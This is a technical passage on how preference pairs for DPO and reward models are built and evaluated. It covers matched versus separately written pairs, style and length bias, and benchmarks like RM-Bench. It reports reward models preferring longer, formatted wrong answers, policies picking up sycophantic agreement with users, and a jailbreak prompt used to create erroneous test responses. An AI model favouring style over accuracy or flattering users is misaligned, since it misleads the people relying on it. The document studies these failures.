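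In the separately written pair from the earlier example, almost nothing cancels, so the update raises or lowers the probability of every word. The winner opens with "Apollo" and the loser with "Collins", so the model becomes more likely to start with the mission and less likely to start with the astronaut. The word "July" appears in both, but the update raises its probability after "landed on 20" and lowers it after "touched down in".

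As a rough calculation, suppose both responses have 300 tokens, every token's gradient has length 1, and the incidental tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions. The gradients of the 598 incidental tokens then add up to a vector of length about 24, because unrelated directions partly cancel, while those of the two tokens for the year add up to at most 2. If the same correction recurs in many pairs, its average stays at 2, while the average of the incidental part shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs and reaches 2 after about 150 pairs.

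This assumes that the useful part of the gradient recurs across pairs. If one pair corrects the date of a Moon landing and the next corrects a drug dose, the two corrections may have little in common, and averaging then weakens both along with the noise. They reinforce each other only if the model represents accuracy in some shared way that both can strengthen. How much it does so is an empirical question that can't be settled from the variance formula or the form of the loss.

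### Do incidental differences average out?

One solution is to collect more pairs, and preference datasets often contain more than 100,000. But the requirement of 320 pairs applies to each kind of quality difference that the model has to learn. If every pair illustrated one kind, the 154,561 pairs for the smaller LLM-jp-4 model would be enough for about 480 kinds at 320 pairs each, or about 8,600 at 18 pairs each. If a few broad kinds of quality cover most of what matters, either number is ample and matching mainly saves money.

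Averaging works as long as the incidental difference is unrelated to which response wins. For instance, whether a response says "however" or "but" is unrelated if the judge doesn't care and better responses use each word as often as worse ones do. Such differences add noise to the gradient, and more data reduces that noise.

Collecting more pairs does not stop a policy from learning a trait that sways the judge. In the worked example, the trait has no connection with quality, and more pairs do give a better estimate of the effect of quality. But the trait also predicts the label. With r at 0 and a consistent judge, someone who looked only at the trait would name the winner in 94.4% of pairs, while someone who looked only at quality would be right in 55.6%. More data makes both patterns clearer, so a policy that learns whatever predicts the label will mostly learn the trait. With r at 0.95,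 the trait predicts 76.3% of winners and quality predicts 73.7%. Matching therefore weakens the trait's influence on what the policy learns, as well as reducing the noise.

Even without a judge, a trait can also predict the winner because of where the responses came from. Curci and colleagues, whose formula for this bias appeared earlier, tested its effect in training. They took a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a judge, then kept the prompts and replaced each pair with a source-labelled pair from a larger and a smaller model of the same family. Training on the original data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score across four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the new pairs lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several choices of the two models.

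During training, these policies separated winners from losers more easily than policies trained on the original data, but they did worse on the benchmarks, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise the larger model's style. Drawing the responses from more models, still without a judge, partly closed the gap for most of the policies tested. The results show that a large dataset offers little protection when an incidental trait is on the same side of most pairs. They don't show that matched pairs would have done better, because all the responses in these experiments were separately written.

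### Can the learner adjust for the trait?

If the trait is visible, a learner might not need matched pairs at all. A statistician would include it in the model and estimate the effects of quality and the trait together:

P(response 1 wins) = σ(a·q + b·t)

Here q and t are the differences in quality and in the trait, and a and b are the weights that the judge gives them. For a model of this kind, the amount that each pair reveals about the weights is given by its information matrix, where p is the probability that response 1 wins:

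p(1 − p) × [ q², qt ; qt, t² ]

The matrix for each pair has q² and qt in its first row, and qt and t² in its second. Summing these matrices over all pairs and inverting the total gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights. The q² entry is for quality and the t² entry is for the trait, while the qt entry shows whether the two tend to differ in the same direction.

If quality and the trait vary independently, the qt entries nearly cancel across the dataset. The precision of a then depends mainly on q². A large difference in the trait does little harm because it affects precision only through p(1 − p), which shrinks when the trait makes the verdict predictable. In the Bradley-Terry example with one trait, a learner needs about 760 separately written pairs without adjusting for the trait and about 550 with the adjustment. With closely matched pairs it needs about 410, so the adjustment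 removes most of the advantage of matching.

The adjustment works less well when quality and the trait are correlated. If their differences have a correlation of 0.9 across pairs, only 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the information about quality remains, so the learner needs about five times as many pairs. If every winner is both more accurate and more heavily formatted, and the two differences are always in the same proportion, the learner can't separate the effects of accuracy and formatting with any number of such pairs.

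A language model reads the whole text, so in a sense it observes every incidental trait, but DPO doesn't specify which traits to ignore. A model that fit the labels perfectly would also reproduce the judge's liking for any of these traits. To prevent this, someone has to identify the trait and remove its effect, as Dubois and colleagues did with length in AlpacaEval 2. Jiang and colleagues mention a similar correction for training, R-DPO, which adds a term to discourage the policy from exploiting length. Developers can correct for length because they can count tokens, but they may not know that a judge favors a subtle difference in tone or a particular order of facts. Matching can reduce such differences without anyone having to list them.

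### Varied pairs reveal more traits

However, a pair that differs only in accuracy gives no information about how much people value brevity, tone or layout, because every entry in its information matrix is zero except the one for accuracy. A developer who wants a model to learn all of these may do better with pairs that differ in several ways at once.

Suppose a judge cares about twelve traits, each with a weight of 0.2, and a developer can collect 1,200 pairs. Varying one trait at a time leaves 100 pairs for each trait. If the two responses in every pair instead differ by one unit on all twelve traits, in random directions, each pair gives information about every trait. The verdicts are a little more predictable, which reduces the information from each pair by about a tenth. Overall, the developer learns about eleven times as much about each weight as by varying one trait at a time.

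This gain requires a learner that starts with the right list of traits and adds up their effects correctly. Each pair can fix at most one combination of the traits' weights, so n pairs can determine at most n weights. A language model has far more adjustable features than any dataset has pairs. Many scoring rules will therefore fit the labels equally well, and the training method, rather than the data, determines which one the model learns. A closely matched pair eliminates some wrong rules, because a preference for headings can't explain the label when both responses have the same headings. But a developer who wants the model to learn people's real preferences about headings needs some pairs in which the headings differ.

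The same calculation is also relevant to how large the difference in quality should be. Thurstone pointed out that a 55 to 45 split among judges is a more reliable guide to the distance between two items than 99% agreement. His formula gives the close comparison almost nine times the weight. To simplify the calculation, he left out of these weights the total spread of the judges' impressions, which is the part that a positive correlation reduces.

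For the weight a, however, the relevant quantity is p(1 − p)q², which is small when q is tiny, even if the verdict is close. If the responses differ only in quality and a is 1, the most informative difference is about 2.4, at which the better response wins 92% of the time. Such a pair gives about 44 times as much information about a as one with a difference of 0.2. This favours pairing the best response with the worst. Wide gaps may also help for another reason. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit of greater contrast to better winning responses.

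Large differences can substitute for small ones only if both lie on the same scale. A model that learns from blatant examples not to invent references may also become more careful about a slightly wrong page number. It is less likely to learn from those examples how to recognize that a technically correct explanation will mislead a beginner. When a distinction appears only between two good answers, pairs with a wider gap in quality also differ in other ways, so the developer has to choose between many loosely matched pairs and fewer closely matched ones.

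## Do reward models trained on such pairs miss small differences?

Reward models trained on ordinary preference data missed many small differences in 2023 and 2024, and some regularly scored a wrong answer above a correct one if the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. The best models of 2025 and 2026 catch most small factual errors but are weaker at judging whether a response has followed an instruction exactly.

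### Accuracy by strength of preference

Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch of its Llama 2 data to test two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators had rated how strongly they preferred the response they chose, so *Llama 2* can report accuracy for each rating. The table shows the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness data and the safety model's accuracy on safety data, where chance is 50%.

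| Annotator's rating of the winner | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

On the weakest preferences, both models did little better than chance. This could be due to the models or to the labels, because no model can predict judgments that people make almost at random. *Llama 2* also reports, without giving a figure, that annotators agreed with one another less often on similar responses. "Similar" here refers to quality, since the wording could still differ freely.

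The 54.7% score could come from an accurate reward model or a poor one, depending on how reliable the annotators were. Suppose the annotators' errors were independent of the model's. If they picked the better response in 55% of these pairs, a model that was right 97% of the time would match 54.7% of their labels. If they were right 90% of the time, the same score would mean the model was right only 56% of the time. Two annotators would agree on about half the pairs in the first case and 82% in the second, so their agreement rate on these pairs would show which case is closer to the truth.

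Meta considered accuracy on clear preferences more important for improving the policy than accuracy on slight ones. It changed the reward model's loss to −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m), where m is larger for stronger ratings, to move the scores of clearly unequal responses further apart. The change helped most on pairs that were already easy to separate.

Judge models also produce near-ties. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the two responses equal in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If a dataset still labels one response in each of those pairs as better, the label is arbitrary. A reward model that reproduced all of GPT-4's other preferences would then match only about 91.5% of the labels, because it would match about half of the arbitrary ones by chance. But equal ratings don't prove equal quality, since a ten-point scale can be too coarse to show a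 small difference.

The Bradley-Terry loss treats an arbitrary label like any other. If a pair appears once in the data with one winner, a flexible model can always lower its loss by widening the margin between the two scores, even when people would split evenly between the responses. For this reason, when two responses are equally good, Nath and colleagues leave out the comparison and train the policy only to imitate one of them.

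### A factual error in three styles

A test of small differences needs pairs in which the better response is certain. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, built from 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. For each chat prompt, GPT-4o wrote an accurate response and then, given a jailbreak prompt, inserted factual errors into it. Human annotators checked both versions and discarded the prompt if either failed.

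In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong response only changes "superposition" to "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, which corresponds to a win probability of about 50.2% for the correct version. When the wrong version also included a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66.

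To measure the effect of style, GPT-4o produced each response in three forms: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Each correct form meets each wrong form, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues group them by difficulty:

- In Easy comparisons, the correct response is the more detailed or more formatted one.
- In Normal comparisons, both responses have the same style.
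- In Hard comparisons, the wrong response is the more detailed or more formatted one.

RM-Bench's chat pairs are not perfectly matched in length. The detailed plain-text responses averaged 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, so a preference for length hurts a model slightly even in Normal comparisons. Only the chat pairs were built by inserting errors into a finished response, and they make up 129 of the 1,327 prompts but a quarter of the overall score. For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect answer.

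The best model in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is below chance. On Hard mathematics it scored 28.4%, so it preferred the wrong answer in more than two thirds of those comparisons.

Liu and colleagues also compared reward models from one family trained on different data. The model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons averaged 60.1%, and those trained on StackExchange, Nectar and Chatbot Arena data averaged 56.9%, 54.1% and 52.2%. All four datasets consist of separately written responses. Policies trained with DPO on the same data did 2 to 5 points better when used as scorers.

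Across these four datasets, reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench tended to produce policies that did better on mathematics, code and safety tests. The correlation was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07. This is weak evidence from few models, but the correlation for RewardBench, an older test of reward models, was only 0.21.

### Where reward models stand in 2025 and 2026

RM-Bench scores have risen a great deal since then. The table combines the original results with later ones reported by the developers of the Skywork models and reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

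| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 74.4 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with a 40-million-pair dataset | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

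The V2 developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, several hundred times as many as most public datasets contain. The two best models have 8 billion parameters and Nemotron has 340 billion, so larger models do not explain the improvement.

General-purpose judge models have also improved. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o at 73.1% on RM-Bench and Alibaba's much newer Qwen3.5 27B at 89.8%. The Qwen model reached 91.5% when it could consult a library of rubrics, checklists and code-checking tools.

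RM-Bench takes its prompts from published tests, and its data has been public since 2024, so overlap with later training data is hard to rule out. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reduced this risk by drawing about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. In most of the test, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

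Two parts of RewardBench 2 are directly relevant to small differences. In the Factuality part, some of the wrong responses come from a model that was told to make subtle errors. The best model tested scored 87.2%. In the Precise Instruction Following part, each prompt includes a constraint that software can check, such as a ban on the letter "u". The best score on this part was 66.3%, and many strong models scored 35% to 50%. Each question involves three comparisons, and if these were independent, a score of 66.3% would correspond to about 87% accuracy on each.

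A third part, Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the right answers' scores differ by less than the gap between right and wrong. A reward model can therefore do worse by being too sensitive to differences between right answers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score, 84.1%, but several models with lower overall scores beat its 81.2% on Ties.

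A year later, Chen and colleagues reported 85.0% on RewardBench 2 for their judge with its library, barely above 84.1%. In the results they compile, ordinary reward models do worse on instruction following. IF-RewardBench measures how well a model's ranking of responses matches the correct one, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. The Skywork model that scored 92.8% on RM-Bench averaged only 0.133, meaning it put about 57% of response pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. Qwen3.5 27B averaged 0.411 on its own and 0.524 with a library designed for instruction following. A high score on RM-Bench therefore shows that a model can spot certain errors, mostly of fact, reasoning and safety, but is little evidence that it can detect other small differences.

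### Length, layout and agreement with the user

Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Singhal and colleagues that the longer response won 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. Although this imbalance was mild, the scores of reward models trained on the data correlated strongly with length. A plausible reason is that length is related to winning in the same way across many pairs, while factual errors vary with the subject.

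Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 public preference pairs. In one run, its accuracy on RM-Bench's chat prompts was 91.7% on Easy, 70.8% on Normal and 30.5% on Hard. Thurstone's method converts these percentages into standard deviations, giving about 0.55 for the factual error and about 0.95 for the style advantage. The errors did affect the model's scores, but length and layout affected them nearly twice as much.

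SteerRM, a 2026 method by Sun and colleagues, isolates the effect of formatting by finding the features in a reward model's internal activity that respond to it and suppressing them. It does this while the model scores a response, without retraining. According to Wang and colleagues, this raised one 8-billion-parameter model's Hard accuracy by 10.3 points, lowered its Easy accuracy by 5.5 points and left its Normal accuracy almost unchanged.

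Agreement with the user is harder to isolate. When a user mentions a true belief, an accurate response will agree with it, so in such pairs agreement legitimately predicts the winner. A tester can remove headings without changing any facts, but usually can't reverse a response's agreement with the user without changing what it claims. Wang and colleagues report that Fein and colleagues (2026) found a bias toward agreement in five reward models, including some from the Skywork V2 series, along with biases toward length and toward particular models' styles. These biases have therefore persisted as RM-Bench scores rose. The increase in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues link to Olmo 3's training pairs is another example.

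Length isn't always incidental either, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried to remove its influence. They estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then calculated weights that should worsen performance on Easy and improve it on Hard, and retrained the model on the same pairs. Over five runs, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, Easy fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%, and Normal fell from 70.6% to 69.1%.

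Retraining with the new weights made the model far worse at preferring a helpful answer to a refusal when a request only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The method had given less weight to a small class of training pairs that contain a short refusal and a much longer helpful answer, because the longer response was preferred. Limiting the change to those pairs recovered about two thirds of the loss.

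As a check, the researchers also set the weights from length alone. Hard accuracy then rose to 72.0%, but Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 dropped by 9.4 points. The model had mostly switched from scoring long answers higher to scoring short ones higher. A high Hard score is therefore a good sign only if Easy accuracy stays high too, as it does for the best Skywork models.

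### Training on one change at a time

Reweighting can only use the pairs that a dataset already contains. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead add new pairs in which an editor changes one aspect of quality. Their method, Crome, starts from UltraFeedback and proceeds in four steps:

- A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that matter for a good answer to the question, such as accuracy or relevance.
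- It rewrites a weaker response to improve one attribute, or a stronger response to make one attribute worse. The better version becomes the winner, and the instructions ask for as little other change as possible.
- The researchers attach pairs of responses to an unrelated question and label them as ties. Neither response answers the new question, so their differences in length, tone and layout should not affect the score.
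- They keep only the new pairs that a reward model trained on the original data gets wrong or is unsure about.

For a tie, the loss is −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when d is 0, so ties train the reward model to ignore the differences between the two responses, without anyone having to list the incidental traits in advance. The edited pairs train it to recognize which changes should alter a score.

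Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a plain reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons involving responses to other questions. With Gemma 2 9B and the Bradley-Terry loss, accuracy on the original RewardBench was 79.1% for the plain model, 83.5% for RRM and 85.5% for Crome. Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety, where Crome scored 84.1% and RRM scored 73.1%. Crome did worse than RRM on the difficult chat comparisons, scoring 65.8% to RRM's 69.2%.

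A second test, reWordBench, applies 23 changes that should not affect which response the reward model prefers, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. When the reward model took both responses as input together, Crome beat the baselines on 21 of the 23. The researchers then replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma 3 27B as the editor, and Crome still scored 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 64.7% for RRM. This suggests the gains don't depend entirely on a strong editor model.

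The ties contributed part of the benefit, since Crome did worse with the edited pairs alone than it did after adding any kind of tie the researchers tried. This is probably because edits that improve accuracy often add length too, and ties on an unrelated question teach the model not to score a response higher just for being longer.

The paper's mathematical analysis assumes ideal edits that change one attribute and leave every incidental trait alone, so it doesn't account for this problem. Under that assumption, the number of edited pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of incidental traits.

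RewardBench is also a weak test of small differences. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as nearly saturated, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance by the policies trained with them. Srivastava and colleagues did not test Crome on RM-Bench, where the effect of style would have been easier to see. They did have their reward models choose from 32 responses to each RewardBench prompt, with GPT-4 as the judge. Crome's choice beat the plain model's in 44.8% of comparisons, lost in 21.9%, and tied in the rest.

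### Noise, scarcity or uncontrolled differences?

A reward model may miss small differences because the labels on pairs close in quality are noisy, because it was trained on too few such pairs, or because the responses within its pairs also differed in ways nobody controlled. The remedy for noisy labels is relabelling, the remedy for too few close pairs is collecting more, and the remedy for uncontrolled differences is rewriting the responses or reweighting the pairs.

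Random labelling errors slow learning but don't reverse it. If the better response would win 60% of verdicts and 30% of the labels then flip at random, it still wins 54%. A learner then needs about 625 pairs instead of 100 to distinguish its win rate from 50% at two standard errors. With too little evidence about quality, accuracy also drifts toward 50%.

Neither fault explains accuracy far below 50%, which requires a model to give higher scores to some feature of the wrong responses. The 28.4% on Hard mathematics in 2024 and the 30.5% on Hard chat for Wang and colleagues' model are therefore clear signs of uncontrolled differences in the training data, which here act as a consistent bias and not just as the random noise described earlier.

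Llama 2's results can't distinguish between the causes, because each would lower accuracy on weaker preferences, and the noise affects the test labels as well as the training labels. RM-Bench removes the noise from the test. Comparing its Normal and Hard results shows whether a model fails to detect errors or detects them but scores the wrong answer higher for its style.

Wang and colleagues went further by reweighting the training data. They added no pairs, so scarcity can't explain the Hard failures that reweighting removed. Label noise is harder to rule out, because about 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the winner and the loser. They also used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result. Even so, the model got about three in ten Normal comparisons wrong, so correcting for style did not help the model notice errors it had overlooked.

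Better data can fix many of those misses. Between the first Skywork series and the second, Normal accuracy on RM-Bench rose from about 74% to 95% for models built on Llama 3.1 8B, so a model of that size can detect most of the benchmark's errors. But the developers changed both the number of pairs and how they selected them, and either change could have reduced noise, scarcity or bias. The underlying model also matters, since the V2 model built on Qwen3 8B reached only 85.7%.

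Crome also changes several things at once. Its filter supplies more difficult pairs, its edits reduce incidental differences, and its ties discourage the model from using the incidental differences that remain. The benefit from the ties is the easiest to interpret because they contain no information about which response is better, so they can help only by teaching the model which differences to ignore.

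A cleaner experiment would train reward models on separately written pairs and on rewritten pairs, separately for each kind, with the same prompts, verified verdicts, equal numbers of pairs and the same gap in quality. It would then repeat the training with some labels flipped and with fewer pairs. None of these studies did this. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues came closer by building both kinds of pairs from the same prompts, but they used them to train policies, not reward models.

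## Does rewriting one response into the other teach the model more?

Policies trained on rewritten pairs usually do better than policies trained on separately written pairs for the same prompts. The advantage is large in comparisons where a strong model writes every winning response, and small or uncertain where the policy writes both responses. In several experiments, the editor is a stronger model than the policy, so the rewritten winner may also contain better text, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of close matching.

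Two groups published direct tests in August 2024. Jiang and colleagues corrected the losing responses in existing datasets, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built both rewritten and separately written pairs from the same prompts. In other studies, people or the model being trained corrected the responses.

### Correcting the losing response

BMC, a method from Jiang and colleagues, starts with an ordinary preference pair. GPT-4 receives the prompt and both responses, and makes the smallest changes that would improve the losing response, using the winning response as a guide. The edited response then replaces the original winner. Given the Apollo 11 response "Collins remained in the command module as his two crewmates touched down in July 1968", an ideal editor would change only the year.

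For question answering and mathematics, GPT-4 corrected the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B's answers, using the dataset's reference answers (the original winners) as a guide. For 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the mathematics pairs, GPT-4 replied that the answer was already good enough, and the researchers removed those prompts from both the original and rewritten datasets. For open-ended instructions, they used 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs to train two policies, one based on Llama 3 8B and one on Mistral 7B. Editing the UltraFeedback pairs cost about $876, or 1.4 cents a pair.

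The table compares ordinary DPO on the original pairs and on the rewritten ones. The first two rows show average accuracy on four tests each, and the others show win rates against GPT-4 models, all in percent.

| Test | Before DPO | Original pairs | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 59.0 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Mathematics | 47.6 | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 7.5 | 16.0 | 20.6 |
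| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 4.7 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 2.6 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 8.1 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 5.9 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 2.2 | 13.6 | 15.9 |

The question-answering result is the easiest to interpret, because the tests have known answers and the losing responses are the same in both datasets. Accuracy rose by 2.6 and 3.2 points on the two tests whose training questions the researchers had used, and by 0.4 and 2.3 points on the other two. GPT-4 didn't have to supply the correct answers, because it was given the reference answers. However, supervised fine-tuning had already trained the policy to imitate those reference answers, so it may have had little left to learn from the original winners, whereas the edited winners were new text.

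For Llama 3 8B, the whole gain on AlpacaEval 2 comes from the length correction. Before the correction, the policy trained on rewritten pairs won slightly less often, and its responses were about a quarter shorter. The gain could still be a real benefit of rewriting. In ordinary pairs the longer response tends to win, but an editor who makes few changes keeps the length similar, so the policy has less reason to learn that longer is better. The length correction is imperfect, though, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On Arena-Hard, which compared the answers without a length correction, the Llama policy lost 0.8 points, which is within the judge's noise, and the Mistral policy gained 2.3.

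A different loss could achieve as much without any rewriting. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides each response's log-probability by its length and doesn't use a reference model. The Llama policy trained with SimPO on the original pairs scored 21.3% on the length-controlled measure and 26.6% on Arena-Hard, both higher than with DPO on rewritten pairs. Adding the full BMC method to SimPO raised the length-controlled score by only 0.6 points, but question-answering accuracy by 2.5. Rewriting therefore probably improved the chat results partly by controlling length.

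### More weight for the changed words

When an editor changes only a few words, DPO still adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in each response. The second step of BMC gives the changed words more influence. An edit-distance algorithm finds the tokens that differ between the two responses, and the loss multiplies each token's contribution by a weight:

λₜ = 1 + min(1 / π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎), δ) for a changed token, and λₜ = 1 for an unchanged one

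The DPO loss then becomes

L = −log σ( β Σ λₜ log [π_θ(wₜ) / π_ref(wₜ)] − β Σ λₜ log [π_θ(lₜ) / π_ref(lₜ)] )

where wₜ and lₜ are tokens of the winning and losing responses, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding text. The weight is higher for tokens that the policy considers unlikely, and δ caps it. Suppose δ is 3. A changed token with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. One with a probability of 0.1 would get 1 + 10, but the cap reduces this to 4. No changed token gets a weight below 2, because a probability can't exceed 1. During each update the training program treats the weights as constants, so the policy can't reduce the loss by manipulating them.

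In the winning response, a low probability suggests that the policy hasn't yet learned the correction. In the losing response, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the point where the response goes wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage usually has a low probability and the following tokens much higher ones. If a response wrongly puts Buzz Aldrin in lunar orbit, for example, the mistake lies in "Buzz", and "Aldrin" follows almost automatically.

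On the rewritten pairs, the weights added 1.7 points in question answering, 0.5 in mathematics and 1.8 on the length-controlled measure for Llama 3 8B. On the original pairs, they added 1.2, 0.5 and 1.7. The gains are similar, so the weights probably help for a reason other than locating the editor's corrections. In separately written pairs, most tokens count as changed, so the weights mainly emphasise tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. On the original pairs, the weights reached 62.5% in question answering, compared with 61.5% for an alternative in which another language model scored how much each token helped or harmed the response.

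The complete method, with rewritten pairs and weights, scored 65.1% in question answering and 49.6% in mathematics. Its advantage was larger on the largest model tested, Qwen2.5 14B, where it scored 45.1% on the length-controlled measure, compared with 36.3% for DPO on the original pairs. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 40.9% and 33.6%. The researchers didn't train that model on rewritten pairs without the weights, so the effect of the rewritten pairs alone is unknown.

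A more direct test of what a policy has learned is whether it scores the winning response higher in pairs it hasn't trained on. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the policy trained with BMC ranked 73.6% correctly and the one trained with DPO ranked 72.2%. The improvement is small, although noise in UltraFeedback's labels limits how much any method could improve.

### Is it the match or the better winner?

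An editor can also produce a matched pair by writing a worse version of the winner and using it as the new loser. The winner itself stays the same, so any gain has to come from the new loser and its closeness to the winner. Jiang and colleagues tried this, and they also tried editing in both directions without showing GPT-4 the other response. All their results in the table, including the row for the original pairs, use the word weights.

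| Pairs | Question answering | Mathematics | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4 improves the loser and sees the winner | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 improves the loser without seeing the winner | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 worsens the winner and sees the loser | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4 worsens the winner without seeing the loser | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

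In question answering, rewriting the winner to make it worse gave most of the benefit of rewriting the loser to make it better. It gave none of that benefit in mathematics, and at most 1.2 of a possible 4.7 points in the chat test. So outside question answering, closely matching the two responses did little by itself, and most of the gain appeared only when GPT-4 had also written part of the winner.

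Another explanation from Jiang and colleagues is that language models are trained to write good text and are bad at imitating realistic mistakes. In their measurements of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, GPT-4's improved responses scored 0.88 against the original winners, but its worsened responses scored only 0.73 against the original losers. An artificial mistake might teach the policy to avoid something it would never have written. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from the simpler one that better winners make better training data. The finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the winner's quality is important would support the simpler explanation.

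The researchers also tested a baseline that produces similar responses without editing. They gave the fine-tuned model the opening of the winning response and used its continuation as the loser. For Llama 3 8B, DPO on these pairs scored 60.9% in question answering, 47.8% in mathematics and 15.2% on the length-controlled measure, all slightly below DPO on the original pairs. The researchers attribute this to the similarities being only superficial. Another weakness is that the continuation is assumed to be worse, even if it is as good as the text it replaces.

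They also sorted 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, divided them into six equal groups, and trained a separate Llama 3 8B policy with DPO on each. The average distance, where 0 means identical, was 0.57 in the closest group and 0.95 in the furthest. From closest to furthest, the length-controlled win rates were 7.7%, 9.5%, 10.5%, 10.0%, 8.6% and 7.9%. The model scored 7.5% before DPO, so training on the closest pairs made almost no difference that this test could detect. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 10% has a standard error of about one point, so the rise towards the middle is plausible, but the exact ranking of neighbouring groups is unreliable.

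Rewriting the responses raised the score in every group. In the closest group, the distance fell from 0.57 to 0.45 and the win rate rose from 7.7% to 10.8%. In the fourth group, the distance fell from 0.76 to 0.61 and the win rate rose from 10.0% to 14.3%. Closeness alone doesn't explain these results, because the closest original pairs had a lower win rate than the original pairs in the fourth group. A pair can be close because two models happened to give nearly the same answer, which may leave little quality difference to learn. GPT-4 also left large differences in wording despite its instructions, so these results are weak evidence about pairs that differ in only a word or two.

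### Four datasets from the same prompts

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed their experiment to compare rewritten pairs with the alternatives a developer would otherwise use. They took 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that had already been through Meta's preference training, on four datasets:

- In the rewritten pairs, the policy writes the losing response and GPT-4 Turbo edits it to make the winning one. They call this method CLAIR, for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions.
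- In the on-policy pairs, the policy writes both responses and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better one.
- In the off-policy pairs, both responses and their ranking come from UltraFeedback. About 80% of the winners came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct.
- In the unedited GPT-4 pairs, the policy writes the losing response and GPT-4 Turbo writes the winning one from the prompt alone.

The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to make each response clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything it didn't correct. They discarded edits that changed the length too much, which usually meant GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task. This left about 29,000 rewritten pairs, compared with 32,000 on-policy ones.

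The unedited GPT-4 pairs control for the editor's ability. A stronger model also writes the winning responses in that dataset, but the average word overlap is 24%, compared with 43% in the rewritten pairs.

### A separate push for each response

The experiment also tested a new family of losses, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). DPO can reduce its loss while the winner becomes less likely, whereas APO specifies which way each response should move. With r(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], the version called APO-zero has the loss

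L = −σ(r(x, y_w)) + σ(r(x, y_l))

The first term falls as the winner becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, and the second falls as the loser becomes less likely. Each response has its own sigmoid, so how strongly training pushes its probability up or down depends only on its own score r, in proportion to σ(r)(1 − σ(r)). The push is strongest at the start of training, when r is 0, and weakens as the response's probability moves away from its starting value.

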